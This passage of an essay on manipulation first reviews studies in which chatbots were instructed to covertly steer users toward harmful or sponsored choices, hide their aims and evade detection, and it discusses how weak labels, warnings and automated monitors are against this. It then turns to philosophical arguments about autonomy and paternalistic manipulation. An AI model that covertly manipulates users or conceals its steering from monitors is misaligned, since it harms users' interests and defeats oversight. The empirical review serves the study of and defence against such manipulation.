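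In the shopping problems, people with the manipulative assistant switched to a harmful option in about 61% of cases, against 28% with the neutral one. (The paper's abstract gives 62% and 36%.) In the emotional problems, the figures were 42% and 13%. A third assistant, which had both a hidden aim and a list of manipulative tactics from psychology, did no more harm than the one with only a hidden aim. These are large effects, but the participants were not spending their own money or dealing with their own boss. The results also depend on the researchers' view of what is harmful. For example, they counted venting one's feelings as harmful, which some people might reasonably dispute.

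*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger set of trials that Google DeepMind ran. The researchers recruited 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India to consider a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. A third read cards that favoured one side. The rest talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a covert goal. The researchers instructed one version to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear and false urgency, and the other to pursue the goal without deceiving anyone.

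The researchers measured separately how often the model used manipulative tactics and how often people moved toward its position. In the policy conversations, the version told to manipulate used at least one of eight tactics in 30.3% of its replies, compared with 8.8% for the other version. Yet the version told to manipulate was often no more successful. Appeals to guilt and fear even correlated with less change of mind, while disparaging other people or groups correlated with more, but these exploratory correlations don't establish causation.

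Gemini beat the cards most clearly on investments and least clearly on supplements, where the version without manipulative instructions was worse than the cards at strengthening views people already leaned towards. People found the model more repetitive and less knowledgeable about health, perhaps because its safety training made it cautious. Results in India usually differed from those in the other two countries. Akbulut and colleagues counted any change towards the model's goal as a success, so they can't say how many people it manipulated and how many it persuaded fairly.

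If manipulative tactics add little to one-sided advocacy, an adviser who gives them up loses little persuasive power, so it is easier to ask him to do so. It also means that someone who checks his words for appeals to fear and false urgency may be looking for tactics he doesn't need in order to persuade.

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 American e-book readers choose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500. The software picked a fifth of the books at random to be "sponsored". Some people used an ordinary search page that listed sponsored books first, and others used a chatbot running on one of five leading models. Afterwards, everyone could say whether they had noticed any bias and which books it favoured. The last column of the table gives the average share of those guesses that were right, counting people who noticed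 no bias as zero.

| How people shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

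The chatbots rarely invented facts. The tactics most closely associated with success were adding caveats about the other books and describing them flatly. Like the adviser who mentions only the survival figure, a chatbot can give a slanted account using only true statements.

Participants could swap their book for a dollar. Only about a third kept the book, but the share was about the same whether or not the chatbot had tried to persuade them. When participants learned which books were sponsored, the share keeping the book fell by about 5 percentage points, so most of those who had kept their book still wanted it. Salvi and colleagues take these results as a sign of real conviction. The sponsored books may also simply have been good enough to keep, since they were a random fifth of a catalogue of well-liked titles. The trial therefore shows that a chatbot can easily redirect a choice, but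 it provides little evidence about whether a chatbot could get people to choose something bad for them.

### Who notices?

Only 22% of people with the chatbot that openly tried to persuade them reported any bias, as did 15% of those with the chatbot that hid its attempt. *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (2024) had reached a similar conclusion in an earlier experiment with a choice between two products. In the trial by Sabour and colleagues, 13% to 29% of people with a manipulative assistant mentioned signs of a hidden motive in the shopping problems, and 8% to 10% did in the emotional ones. The researchers hadn't asked about motives, so more people may have had suspicions they didn't mention. Still, over three quarters of people in every group called their assistant helpful.

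People are no better at noticing falsehoods. In the comparison with debaters, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up. People's feeling that they had learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. People who know a lot about AI or use it often seem just as likely to be deceived, according to Bengio and colleagues.

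But people can resist influence without recognising it as manipulation. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) classified 1,927 messages that people sent to a manipulative chatbot after asking it for advice. Although warnings were on their screens for most of the conversation, people challenged the chatbot's motives in fewer than 5% of messages. In 28% they disputed what it said, for instance by pointing out that the advice didn't fit their circumstances, and in 24% they declined a suggestion, asked for alternatives or otherwise redirected the chatbot. About 40% of messages showed no resistance at all. People who resisted more tended to change their minds less, though they may have had firmer opinions to begin with.

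### Labels and warnings

The simplest warning is a label identifying a text as AI-written. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), policy messages moved opinions by 9.74 points on average. Nearly 95% of people who saw a label believed it, but it made no significant difference to how far their opinions moved. Other results are mixed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a research survey, describes one experiment in which people found arguments significantly less persuasive when a label attributed them to AI, and another in which the label hardly mattered if the message suited the reader's personality. Such a label identifies the author but not the author's aims, so it gives the reader no particular reason to doubt the argument.

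The "Sponsored" labels in the bookshop disclosed which books the chatbot was promoting. They doubled people's accuracy in spotting those books, but the share of people choosing one fell only from 61.2% to 55.5%, which could be chance. Given the margins of error, the labels may have had no effect or may have reduced that share by about 12 points. Even a 12-point drop would leave most of the chatbot's influence intact.

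Warnings during the conversation have worked better. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) gave 150 people two tasks, planning a trip and researching a presentation, with a chatbot that flattered them, favoured certain brands or slipped in things they hadn't asked for. A separate program monitored the conversation and displayed warnings through an animated dog. People followed 71.7% of the slanted recommendations without warnings, compared with 53.7% when they were warned as soon as the program detected a tactic. Three other designs, which either explained the tactics beforehand or made people type a response, had no significant effect.

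The successful warnings didn't make people any better at flagging manipulation. Across the experiment, 80% of participants never flagged a manipulative message. Flattery was the tactic they flagged least often (4% of the time) and obeyed most often (77%). Each group had only about 30 people, so the finding needs repeating, and the warning designs that failed may have had effects too small to detect.

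The strongest result comes from Smith and colleagues, whose 488 American participants asked a chatbot for advice on a subject such as managing money. The chatbot secretly tried to move them towards a harmful belief. After its third reply, half of the participants began to see warnings that highlighted the manipulative phrase, named the tactic and described the hidden motive it might serve. Participants who saw warnings moved 3.3 points towards the harmful belief, 78% less than the 15.3 points for those who did not.

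Two features of the study's design limit what a patient could hope for from such warnings. Every participant talked to a manipulative chatbot, so nobody knows whether the warnings would also have made people reject good advice. They did make people think worse of the chatbot in every respect the researchers asked about, including its competence, and a warning that led people to distrust everything would have produced the same 78%. The warning system also relied on information that a real manipulator won't supply. Before each reply, the chatbot wrote down which tactic and motive it was about to use, and the system read this plan instead of detecting manipulation itself.

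### Automated detectors

Smith and colleagues had first tried to do without the plan. Two of them labelled the tactics and motives in 100 of the chatbot's replies, and a language model labelled the same replies from the text alone. Agreement between the two humans was between 0.35 and 0.49, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The language model's agreement with the humans was between 0.01 and 0.11, barely better than chance. This was a small pilot with one classifier, and others may do better. But the humans' disagreement limits how well any classifier can learn from human labels, and it would be expected if people don't share a definition of manipulation.

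There is even less evidence on how well detection works in unfamiliar cases. Akbulut and colleagues used a language model to count manipulative tactics and tested it against human judgments of 499 replies. They had validated it only on conversations about public policy, so they didn't use it to count tactics in the finance and health trials. The program behind the animated dog looked for the same five kinds of tactic that the researchers had written into the conversations. Neither study shows how a detector would handle a tactic it wasn't set up to find. The experiment in which a model learned to target gullible users gives some reason for pessimism, since standard tests for flattery and toxic language missed the change.

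Monitoring for manipulation also requires access to what the system says and a definition of what to look for, as Bengio and colleagues point out. The bookshop chatbot's slant lay partly in how little it said about other books, which is hard to see in a single reply.

### If protection depends on detection

The bookshop results can be used to estimate how much a person learns from not being suspicious. The accuracy scores imply that about 10% of people suspected bias even when the chatbot described every book neutrally, and 15% did when it was covertly steering them. Suppose one shopping assistant in ten covertly steers its customers in the same way and the others are neutral. Of 1,000 customers, 100 have a steering assistant, and 85 of them suspect nothing. Of the other 900, about 810 suspect nothing. So a customer without suspicions has a 9.5% chance (85 in 895) of having a steering assistant,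 compared with 10% for customers overall. If she does have suspicions, the chance is still only about 14%.

Detection can also work as a deterrent, and here the results are more encouraging. People choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book 20% of the time. The open persuader raised this by 41 percentage points and the hidden one by 21, so hiding roughly halved the chatbot's influence. An adviser who fears exposure may have to be gentler, which benefits the patient even if she never catches him. How much she benefits depends on how well he hides. These chatbots were following a simple instruction to be subtle, and a more capable or more practised influencer might lose much less influence by hiding.

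The best protection demonstrated so far is telling people what their adviser is trying to achieve during the conversation. This requires access to the adviser's instructions or plans, which a regulator might obtain for a commercial chatbot but a patient can't obtain for her doctor. It would also fail if the plans were misleading, or if the adviser had picked up the aim in training without anyone writing it down. The people in these trials talked for minutes to a chatbot they had no history with. No trial has yet followed people who have relied on the same adviser for years and would have to decide whether to believe the adviser or the warning.

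## Autonomy as a good in itself that can be outweighed

Most of the people a chatbot steered towards sponsored books never noticed, and those who kept their book usually still wanted it after learning the truth. If manipulation is bad only because of its effects, it is hard to say what these people lost. One answer is that control over one's own choices is good in itself, so they lost something even if they never feel the loss. On this view, an adviser who manipulates his patient makes something worse even if she ends up healthy and happy and never finds out.

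Darwall (2006), in *The Value of Autonomy and Autonomy of the Will*, describes two versions of this view. In one, which he attributes to Mill, self-government is part of a person's well-being. In the other, it makes an outcome better whether or not it makes anyone better off. The difference matters little in the patient's case, because both count her lost autonomy as a bad result that good results elsewhere can outweigh.

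### What choosing adds

Thomas Hurka argued in 1987 that choosing is good because it makes us agents. If one nurse could have had any of ten careers and another had no alternative, both still became nurses on purpose. But the first also decided not to be a teacher or a carpenter, whereas circumstances settled that for the second. Hurka thinks it is good in itself to determine facts about the world by one's intentions, and the nurse who had a choice has determined more of them. So her life is better in one respect, even if the work and the pay are the same.

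One can object that a shopper choosing among a hundred kinds of toothpaste also determines a great many facts. Hurka's defenders can reply that options count only if they differ in important ways.

The argument fits coercion better than manipulation. The philosopher Joseph Raz, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, says that manipulation doesn't interfere with a person's options but "perverts the way that person reaches decisions". The patient can still choose the drugs, and she rejects them when she agrees to the operation. Hurka's argument applies only if her intention no longer settles which treatment she gets. This is plausible if the adviser could get her to choose either treatment just by selecting which figures to mention, since the outcome then depends on what he wants. It is less plausible if he only makes the operation slightly more likely. So a victim loses more autonomy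 to a more skilled manipulator, whereas an objection based on harm gets weaker as the manipulator's judgment improves.

### Raz on bad choices

A murderer who had ten other options that evening has also determined many facts, but few people would say that this makes the murder any better. Raz's *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) deals with such cases by holding that autonomy is valuable only when a person uses it to pursue something worthwhile. According to Penner's summary of Raz's account in *Taking Raz Seriously*, an autonomous person needs the relevant mental capacities, enough significant options, and independence from coercion and manipulation. Manipulation therefore reduces her autonomy even if all her options stay open.

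Birks and Douglas (2017), in *Two Ways to Frustrate a Desire*, illustrate this with a man reading *War and Peace*. Reading it is worthwhile, and it seems better still that he reads it by choice rather than at gunpoint. On Raz's view, if a man tortures kittens, doing so by choice makes it no better.

Birks and Douglas suspect that the same is true of thinking. In their example, Beata believes that caffeine is bad for Andrew. She could pour his tea into a plant pot or release a spray that removes his desire to drink it. Many people would find the spray worse, and the most promising explanation is that it interferes with his thinking as well as his action. But this explanation works only if thinking for oneself is always valuable. If it is valuable only when it leads to something good, the explanation fails in many of the cases people care about, including many nudges and some uses of hypnosis,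 so anyone who thinks these are especially wrong needs another reason.

Raz's condition protects the patient well enough, because both of her treatments are reasonable. It protects a smoker less, because the choice to go on smoking may have no value to lose. It also gives an adviser a new excuse for manipulation, because if he thinks refusing the operation would be a senseless waste, he can conclude that no valuable autonomy is at stake.

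Raz opposed forcing people out of vices that harm nobody else. One reason was that punishments such as prison reduce a person's autonomy in general, not only her freedom to do the bad thing. This reason has little force against a trick that changes one decision without affecting the rest of her life. He also thought that coercion and manipulation express disrespect, but that objection is not about how much valuable autonomy people have.

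Other philosophers think the condition is too strict. David Enoch, in *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy*, argues that autonomy can have value outside the pursuit of the good and that bad options can matter to it. Wall, in *Autonomy and Options*, argues that some people need access to bad options for an adequate range. For instance, an accountant who has never had the chance to steal has had little opportunity to choose honesty. If Enoch and Wall are right, the smoker loses something when a friend tricks her into quitting, though the loss may be small compared with the gain to her health.

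### What it takes to outweigh autonomy

Suppose the better treatment is worth 10 units of welfare. The patient would choose it 70% of the time on her own, and the adviser would choose it 90% of the time, so steering her gains her an average of 2 units. Suppose steering also takes away 3 units of autonomy, although nobody knows how to measure such a thing. The adviser should then leave her alone, because steering would make things worse by 1 unit overall. Unlike a felt insult, the loss of autonomy remains even if he hides what he is doing.

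But if the better treatment is worth 20 units, steering the patient gains 4 and the loss of autonomy is still 3, so the adviser should steer her. The break-even point is 15, and giving autonomy more weight only moves that point. With a gap of 20 percentage points between the adviser and the patient, steering is justified once the better treatment is worth more than five times the loss of autonomy. Setting the loss at 30 would rule out steering only until the treatment was worth 150. There is also a limit to how high we can set the loss, because a figure high enough to protect her in matters of life and death would make it terrible to trick a friend into seeing a better film.

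A natural response is that control over a big decision is worth more than control over a small one. For example, the loss of autonomy might always count for 30% of the stakes. Raising the stakes would then make no difference, but the patient's ability to choose well would matter. The last two rows of the table are for a patient so frightened that she has only a 50% chance of choosing well.

| Patient's chance of choosing well | Value of the better treatment | Gain from steering | If autonomy always costs 3 | If autonomy costs 30% of the stakes |
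|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 10 | 2 | Leave her alone | Leave her alone (cost 3) |
| 70% | 20 | 4 | Steer | Leave her alone (cost 6) |
| 50% | 10 | 4 | Steer | Steer (cost 3) |
| 50% | 20 | 8 | Steer | Steer (cost 6) |

With proportional weights, even an adviser who was never wrong would do as much harm as good by steering the first patient. But the frightened patient is not protected from the adviser who is right 90% of the time, whatever the stakes. Proportional weights therefore protect people who choose fairly well but not those who choose badly, who may also be the easiest to manipulate.

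The view that no amount of welfare can make up for any loss of autonomy seems too strict. It would make it wrong to give someone in agony a painkiller that clouded her judgment for an afternoon, at least if the pain itself left her able to think. Jonathan Glover granted in 1977 that people might give up their autonomy to escape hideous torture or madness, and it is hard to believe that they would be making a mistake. Almost anything we do also carries some small risk to somebody's autonomy, so we could hardly ever decide anything on the basis of welfare. And the view still wouldn't rule out manipulation, because it forbids trading autonomy for welfare but allows giving up a little autonomy to gain much more of it.

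### Manipulating people for the sake of autonomy

If autonomy is a good to promote, it counts equally whoever has it. Suppose a surgeon is about to manipulate five patients into having operations, and the only way to stop him is to frighten a sixth into making a complaint she had decided not to make. If each person affected would lose 3 units of autonomy, frightening her would sacrifice 3 units to save 15, so anyone who wants to maximise autonomy overall should do it. Darwall makes a similar point. If seeing you interfere with A would shock B out of interfering with C in exactly the same way, the value of autonomy gives you no reason, on balance, to leave A alone, since one interference will happen either way.

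The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell accepts such trades in principle. He argues that someone who values autonomy above happiness can still be a consequentialist, someone who thinks we should bring about the best results. For this kind of consequentialist, the best result is that people get to live the lives they want. Only people's wishes about their own lives count. If a young man wants to leave a strict religious community, it doesn't matter how many of his neighbours want him to stay, although it would matter if his leaving endangered their lives.

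Chappell applies this to the case in which you can stop a trolley from killing five people only by pushing a man off a footbridge into its path. Pushing him lets five people, rather than one, have the future they want. People often say that respect for autonomy means letting the man decide what happens to his body, but they don't say the same about the five. Chappell thinks there are good practical reasons for giving people a right not to be pushed, but that the value of autonomy doesn't by itself favour the one over the five. That seems correct, so anyone who would refuse to frighten the sixth patient needs a reason besides the amount of autonomy in the world.

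On Chappell's view, we also need to specify what we are promoting. Deferring to someone can mean deferring to what she ultimately wants, or to what she chooses even when the choice is imprudent. The 90% adviser can claim to do the first, because his steering gets the patient what she wants, judged by her own values, more often than her own decisions do. On this reading, he may be promoting her autonomy by manipulating her. His steering counts as a loss only on the second reading, and we must then weigh that loss as before.

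A person can also lose autonomy now and gain it later, as in the case of Tonya, who is tempted to return to an abusive partner. *The Loss of Autonomy in Abused Persons* (2018) takes it as common ground that abuse reduces a person's autonomy. If Irving's trick would reduce Tonya's autonomy by 3 units and each year with her partner would reduce it by 2, Irving should trick her if he expects that she would otherwise stay for two years or more. He should include in the same calculation the risk that his forecast is wrong and the risk that she will come to rely on him whenever she has to make a decision.

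Aeon's *How to tell the difference between persuasion and manipulation* (2018) has a version of this case in which friends keep a woman called Amy from going back to her partner by making her falsely believe that the partner was also unfaithful. Many people still find this morally dodgy, even if Amy is better off for it. Someone who wants to promote autonomy can explain part of this reaction if an honest method would have brought the same gain in autonomy without the loss. If no honest method would have worked, they can say only that the gain outweighed the loss.

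The same reasoning can justify manipulating our patient. Suppose the operation would give her three more years of life, on average, than the drugs would, and that each year of running her own life counts for 2 units of autonomy. Tricking her into the operation then takes away 3 units and adds 6. This calculation doesn't consider her health or happiness, or whether she would have preferred a shorter life with more time at home. We could avoid this result by measuring autonomy by how far she lives the life she wants, rather than by how long she governs herself. But that measure helps justify manipulation by the 90% adviser, who knows better than she does how to get her that life.

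### Would we let experts choose for us?

So far we have assumed that autonomy has some value of its own. Varelius (2006), in *The value of autonomy in medical ethics*, concludes that in medicine it has only instrumental value. As part of his case, he replies to the common argument that we must value making our important choices for its own sake, because we wouldn't hand them over even to people we believed would choose better.

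Varelius doubts that we would refuse. He describes a woman who badly wants a good marriage and a satisfying job but has found neither. She knows of studies showing that people are happier with partners and jobs that experts have picked. He says she would surely be glad of the help. He then imagines that she turns it down, goes through two divorces, hates her work and starts drinking. When a friend asks whether she can find anything of value in her life, she answers that at least "it is me who has brought about this disaster!" We could take this only as a bitter joke, but Varelius thinks it would be a serious answer if autonomy were valuable apart from well-being.

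One could reply that A can value her autonomy and still value a good marriage more. Varelius answers that, according to the argument he is attacking, we would refuse to give up our choices at all. This is a fair answer to that argument, but it shows only that autonomy can be outweighed, which most of its defenders accept. Raz could add that A's joke is what we should expect if choosing for oneself has value only when it leads to something good. A better test would compare two equally happy marriages, one that A chose and one that experts arranged. Many people would think the first was better in some way, though it is hard to imagine the two without supposing that A enjoys having chosen.

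Varelius comes closer to such a test with B, who likes her fiancé and her job and could gain only a little from the experts. If she refuses their help, he says, it may be because she is attached to what she has, or because she doubts that the experts know her as well as she knows herself. Both reasons concern her well-being, and Varelius reports that he is reluctant to let others choose for him for reasons of the same kind. His explanations are plausible, and they make such reluctance weaker evidence that autonomy is intrinsically valuable. But they don't rule out that some people refuse because they value choosing for its own sake, or show that these people would be mistaken.

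Varelius argues that delegating a choice doesn't make a person less autonomous. A patient who agrees to surgery doesn't choose each cut, but she is still in control, because she decided to have the surgery and can usually withdraw her consent. Delegation can even increase her autonomy by making her life go more as she wants. Varelius adds the condition that nobody manipulated or coerced her into handing over the choice. An adviser who steers the patient without asking doesn't meet this condition, and she can't withdraw her consent to something she doesn't know about. So even if we would all happily delegate to experts, we could still object to their manipulating us.

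Walker (2020), in *Value of choice*, suggests another way to explain the difference. He argues that the opportunity to choose can sometimes matter apart from the outcome and the act of choosing. A patient who would have told her doctor to decide may still mind that he never asked. If she delegates the decision, she has used that opportunity, but if he tricks her, he may have taken it away.

Some writers think autonomy can give strong protection even if its value is instrumental. *The Euthyphro Dilemma, Assisted Dying, and a Virtue Ethics Approach to Autonomy* defends respect for a patient's decisions as a means to effective agency, which it describes, much as Hurka does, as having an impact on the world and determining facts about it. It argues that force and deception can't make her agency effective, so doctors should respect even a decision that will reduce her agency. This is surprising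 if respect is a means to agency, because overriding one refusal of life-saving treatment could preserve her agency for decades. The paper also argues that forcing treatment on a competent adult does psychological damage severe enough to outweigh saving her life. That may be true of force, which she would almost certainly notice, but a successful trick might do no such damage.

### Paying to keep control

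Varelius relies on imagined people and his own reactions, but Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, measured what people would give up to keep the right to make a decision. They paired participants in a laboratory and gave one member of each pair the right to choose a project for both of them. Whoever held this right also decided how much effort to put in, which cost money but made the project more likely to succeed. The participant who started with the right stated the minimum effort her partner would have to put in for her to hand it over.

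At that level of effort, she should have been indifferent between keeping the decision and giving it up. Either way, she faced a gamble with known odds and payments. The researchers later had her put a cash value on the same two gambles, presented as ordinary lotteries with no decision attached. If she cared only about the money, she should have valued them equally. But on average, the gamble she had required before giving up the decision was worth about 17% more to her than the one she got by keeping it.

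This design compares each person's choices with her own valuations, so the result doesn't depend on how much she likes risk. Most participants put a positive value on keeping control, and this premium was higher when more money was at stake, which fits the idea that autonomy weighs more in bigger decisions. It was also higher when the partners' interests were more closely aligned, so people weren't just protecting themselves from a partner with different aims.

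Other experiments have found similar premiums and tried to explain them. David Owens, Zachary Grossman and Ryan Fackler had people bet either on themselves or on a partner to answer a quiz question correctly. Given their beliefs about who would get it right, people should have bet on themselves 56% of the time, but they did so 65% of the time. On average, they were willing to give up 8% to 15% of their expected earnings to stay in control. Claudia Neri and Hendrik Rommeswinkel tried to separate the pleasure of choosing from the wish for power over others and the dislike of interference, and found that dislike of interference mattered most. This suggests that much of what people pay for is keeping others out of their affairs, a motive that Hurka's argument about determining facts doesn't capture very well.

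A later experiment had teams make the decision. Teams that reached decisions smoothly put much less value on keeping the right to decide than individuals did, often no detectable value, while teams that argued put a very high value on it. So the value people place on autonomy varies with the circumstances.

Economists call this value intrinsic because people will pay more for control than the money it brings them. When philosophers ask whether autonomy has intrinsic value, they are asking instead whether it is worth having for its own sake. Some people pay extra for a car number plate with a lucky number, but that isn't evidence that the number is worth having. Mill argued that the only evidence we can give that something is desirable is that people desire it. Critics have long replied that "desirable" means worth desiring, and that people can desire things that aren't worth desiring.

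This is not enough reason to dismiss the experiments. If people from many backgrounds still wanted control after thinking carefully about why, that would be some evidence that control is worth wanting, and it is hard to see what better evidence we could have. But these participants were playing for small sums, and nobody asked them to defend their choices. Some may have mistakenly felt that a gamble was safer if they controlled it, or expected to regret a loss more if someone else had caused it.

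The distinction also matters for protection against manipulation. If autonomy were valuable only because people want it, someone could remove the objection to manipulating them by talking them out of wanting autonomy. If it is valuable whether or not people want it, a patient who has happily stopped caring who decides for her has still lost something. But in that case, her adviser can't use a figure like 17% to determine how much that loss should weigh.

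## Autonomy as a claim that others must respect

An adviser who sees his patient's autonomy as a good has to weigh how much of it she would lose by being tricked against what she would gain. He doesn't need to make this comparison if autonomy is a claim, because the patient is then entitled to decide for herself on honest advice, and he may not count the benefit to her as a reason to manipulate her. In *Evaluating Manipulation*, Sunstein (2025) calls this objection Kantian and presents it alongside his own argument from welfare. He thinks the Kantian objection applies equally to lies and to paternalistic coercion.

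### Reasons that no longer count

A judge sometimes has to ignore a confession, even one that may well be true, because the police broke the law to get it. Joseph Raz called rules that work like this exclusionary, meaning that they are reasons not to act on certain other reasons. A constraint against manipulation likewise excludes the patient's benefit as a reason to manipulate her. An adviser may not manipulate her, whether doing so would gain her 2 units of welfare or 200.

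The benefit to her is still a good reason for him to help in other ways, such as explaining the operation a second time, introducing her to someone who has had it, or telling her bluntly that he thinks she is making a mistake.

A claim can also be minor without good results overriding it. If you trick a friend into seeing a better film, the friend has only a minor complaint, but pointing out how good the film was doesn't answer it. Giving autonomy a very heavy weight, by contrast, would make even small tricks terrible.

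Only the person who has a claim can waive it. If the patient tells her adviser to decide for her, he does her no wrong by deciding. But if he tricks her, she doesn't waive her claim by being grateful afterwards. When she recovers and says she is glad he did it, she may be forgiving him, and we forgive people only for things they shouldn't have done. Her gratitude therefore doesn't show that he was within his rights, however good he is at producing it.

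### Where the claim comes from

Immanuel Kant held in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) that we must never use a person merely as a means. The word "merely" leaves room for the ordinary ways we use each other. *Treating persons as means* (Kerstein 2019) gives the examples of diners who use waiters to get their food and students who use professors to learn. But a surgeon who takes organs from an unwilling donor uses the donor merely as a means, however many people the organs would save. Philosophers since Kant have struggled to say exactly what distinguishes using someone merely as a means from ordinary use.

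Kant gives the example of a man who borrows money by promising to repay it when he knows he can't. The lender agrees to make a loan, but he can't agree to what the borrower is really doing because he doesn't know about it. Christine Korsgaard, a modern Kantian, turns this into a test. People can agree to how someone treats them, she argues, only if they know what is going on and have some power over it. The adviser who mentions only the survival figure fails this test. If he said, "I'm leaving out the death rate because it would put you off", the patient could ask for it, and the tactic would probably stop working. His good intentions make no difference, because she still has no chance to agree to the tactic.

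Korsgaard's test works less well for pressure. If the adviser lets the patient see that he will be disappointed in her, she knows what he is doing and can still refuse. Claudia Mills's description, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, covers this case better. Her manipulator treats reasons as "causal levers", so he doesn't care whether a reason is good as long as it works. The encyclopedia warns against leaning too heavily on Kant, whose rational agents are so intellectual that respecting them might rule out any appeal to emotion. That would be absurd in a hospital, where fear is often a reasonable response to the facts.

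Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) gave constraints of this kind their usual name, side constraints. Nozick distinguished the goal of minimising rights violations from a limit on what each of us may do in pursuing any goal. He traced the limit to the fact that people are separate. I may put up with pain at the dentist's for the sake of my teeth, but if you sacrifice me for others, you use me for their benefit, because there is no larger person, "society", who both bears my suffering and enjoys their gain.

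This is a good argument against tricking one person for another's sake, but it doesn't fit beneficent manipulation, where the same person bears the burden and gets the benefit. The patient whose adviser frightens her into a successful operation is more like Nozick at the dentist, except that Nozick chose to go. To object to what the adviser did, we need a reason why the choice belongs to her even when only her own good is at stake.

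In *Harm to Self* (1986), Joel Feinberg compared a person to a sovereign state. Troops who cross a border without permission violate the country's sovereignty even if they do something helpful there, such as mending a bridge. Feinberg thought that adults have the same authority over their own bodies and private lives, including trivial matters, and that this authority takes precedence over their own good. He did allow others to step in when a choice isn't voluntary enough to count as the person's own, for example when a man is about to walk onto a bridge without knowing that it is unsafe. This exception can be abused. An adviser may decide that a frightened patient's refusal isn't really voluntary, but that would at most justify making sure she understands, which he can do honestly.

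Darwall explains the claim as a demand that people have the authority to make of each other. He imagines a middle-aged woman staying with her parents. They think she would be better off if they pestered her into eating her broccoli, even allowing for how much she values making her own decisions. They are almost certainly wrong, but Darwall thinks they would be at fault even if they were right. If she were a small child, they could reasonably have considered only her welfare. But an adult can demand that they leave the decision to her, so they have already failed to respect her by working out whether pestering her would make her better off.

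Darwall builds on another idea of Feinberg's. Feinberg imagined a town called Nowheresville, where people can be very kind but have no notion that they can make claims on one another. They can be sorry when someone treats them badly, but they can't complain that he owed them better. A patient in Nowheresville might have an excellent adviser, but if he tricked her, she could only say that she regretted it.

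### Fair-weather respect

An adviser who has never manipulated anyone may never have had a reason to. Pettit, in *A Conversive Theory of Respect*, compares him to a fair-weather friend. Someone who helps you only when it suits him isn't your friend, even if it happens to suit him every time. In the same way, an adviser respects his patients only if he would still be honest when they disagreed with him, when he was tired, or when honesty would cost him a fee. He can be honest out of habit, provided he would stop and think if something unusual came up, such as a would-be murderer asking where a patient lives.

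Pettit works out what respect requires by looking at conversation. People can offer each other evidence and considerations, which the listener is free to reject, so they can reach agreement without force. Lying breaks the rules of that practice, and so does relying on hidden effects to misdirect someone. Teasing a friend or going for a walk together doesn't break them, so respect isn't limited to exchanging arguments. Pettit also doesn't object to every nudge. Setting a default is acceptable if there has to be one and it doesn't mislead. The adviser who gives only the survival figure can't use this excuse, because he could have given both figures.

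Pettit limits respect in this sense to adults of sound mind, but he sets the bar low enough to include people with biases, blind spots and obsessions. We should assume that strangers meet it unless we learn otherwise, and even people who don't should get treatment as close to respect as possible. A patient so frightened that she has only a 50% chance of choosing well therefore has the same claim to respect as one with a 70% chance, even though she lost her protection when we weighed autonomy in proportion to the stakes.

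### Using someone's own reasoning

Massimo Renzo's *Why Manipulation Is Wrong* (2025) gives the Kantian idea a new form. Renzo thinks a manipulator needs his victim's reasoning, though people often say he gets around it. The victim's agency is, in Renzo's words, "coopted by the manipulator and turned against itself". When the adviser frightens the patient into agreeing to surgery, his plan depends on her ability to respond to reasons, which it wouldn't if he simply sedated her and wheeled her in. She considers what he has told her, draws the conclusion he wanted and signs the form herself.

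Renzo argues that the adviser imposes an end on her even though he is trying to get her what she wants, because he has decided that she should achieve her goal. The adviser treats her happiness as his own end but doesn't treat her as free to choose whether and how to pursue it.

This can't be quite enough. A friend who drives Tonya to a shelter after she decides to leave her abusive partner also makes it his end that she achieve her goal, and an honest adviser also hopes that the patient's reasoning will lead her to the operation. They seem to differ from manipulators in what they would do if Tonya or the patient reasoned her way to a different conclusion. If the patient says that a year at home matters more to her than three extra years of life, the honest adviser changes his plan, whereas the manipulator looks for a more persuasive story. Likewise, the friend would turn the car round if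 Tonya asked, whereas Irving's trick takes away her say over whether to stick to her decision.

Suppose Tonya had told Irving beforehand to say whatever it took if she ever wavered. She would have chosen both the goal and the method, so Renzo's objection no longer seems to apply. Pettit, however, thinks consent removes disrespect only if the person gives it at the time, not on some past occasion she may regret. This would make it almost impossible to waive the claim against being tricked, because a trick seldom works on someone who has just agreed to it. Pettit's rule protects people who have changed their minds for good reasons, but it also stops Tonya from getting a kind of help she may have thought about carefully. It seems better to let her ask for it, as long as she can clearly cancel the request.

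Sarah Buss argued in 2005 that our duties not to manipulate or deceive each other have relatively little to do with the value of autonomy. Her first reason is that the victim still makes her own choice, and the manipulator is usually counting on her to do so. Buss's opponents can answer that false beliefs make a person worse at achieving her chosen ends, which is a loss of autonomy of some sort. That answer applies to a swindler but not to the adviser who is right 90% of the time, because his tricks make the patient more likely to get what she wants. Renzo has a better answer. He agrees with Buss that the victim still chooses, but objects to how the manipulator uses her choice.

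Buss's second reason is that a self-governing person wouldn't always want to be free of manipulation. Much of it is harmless, and some is valuable. Her main example is falling in love, which often involves, and may even need, a good deal of behaviour that we could fairly call manipulative. A man might hide from a woman how nervous he is, or wait a day before replying to her message. The obvious response is that if she would happily agree to this, he isn't wronging her. If he pretends to share her religion, she probably wouldn't agree, and few people would call that harmless. But this response concedes something to Buss, because it implies that manipulation wrongs a person only when she would object to it.

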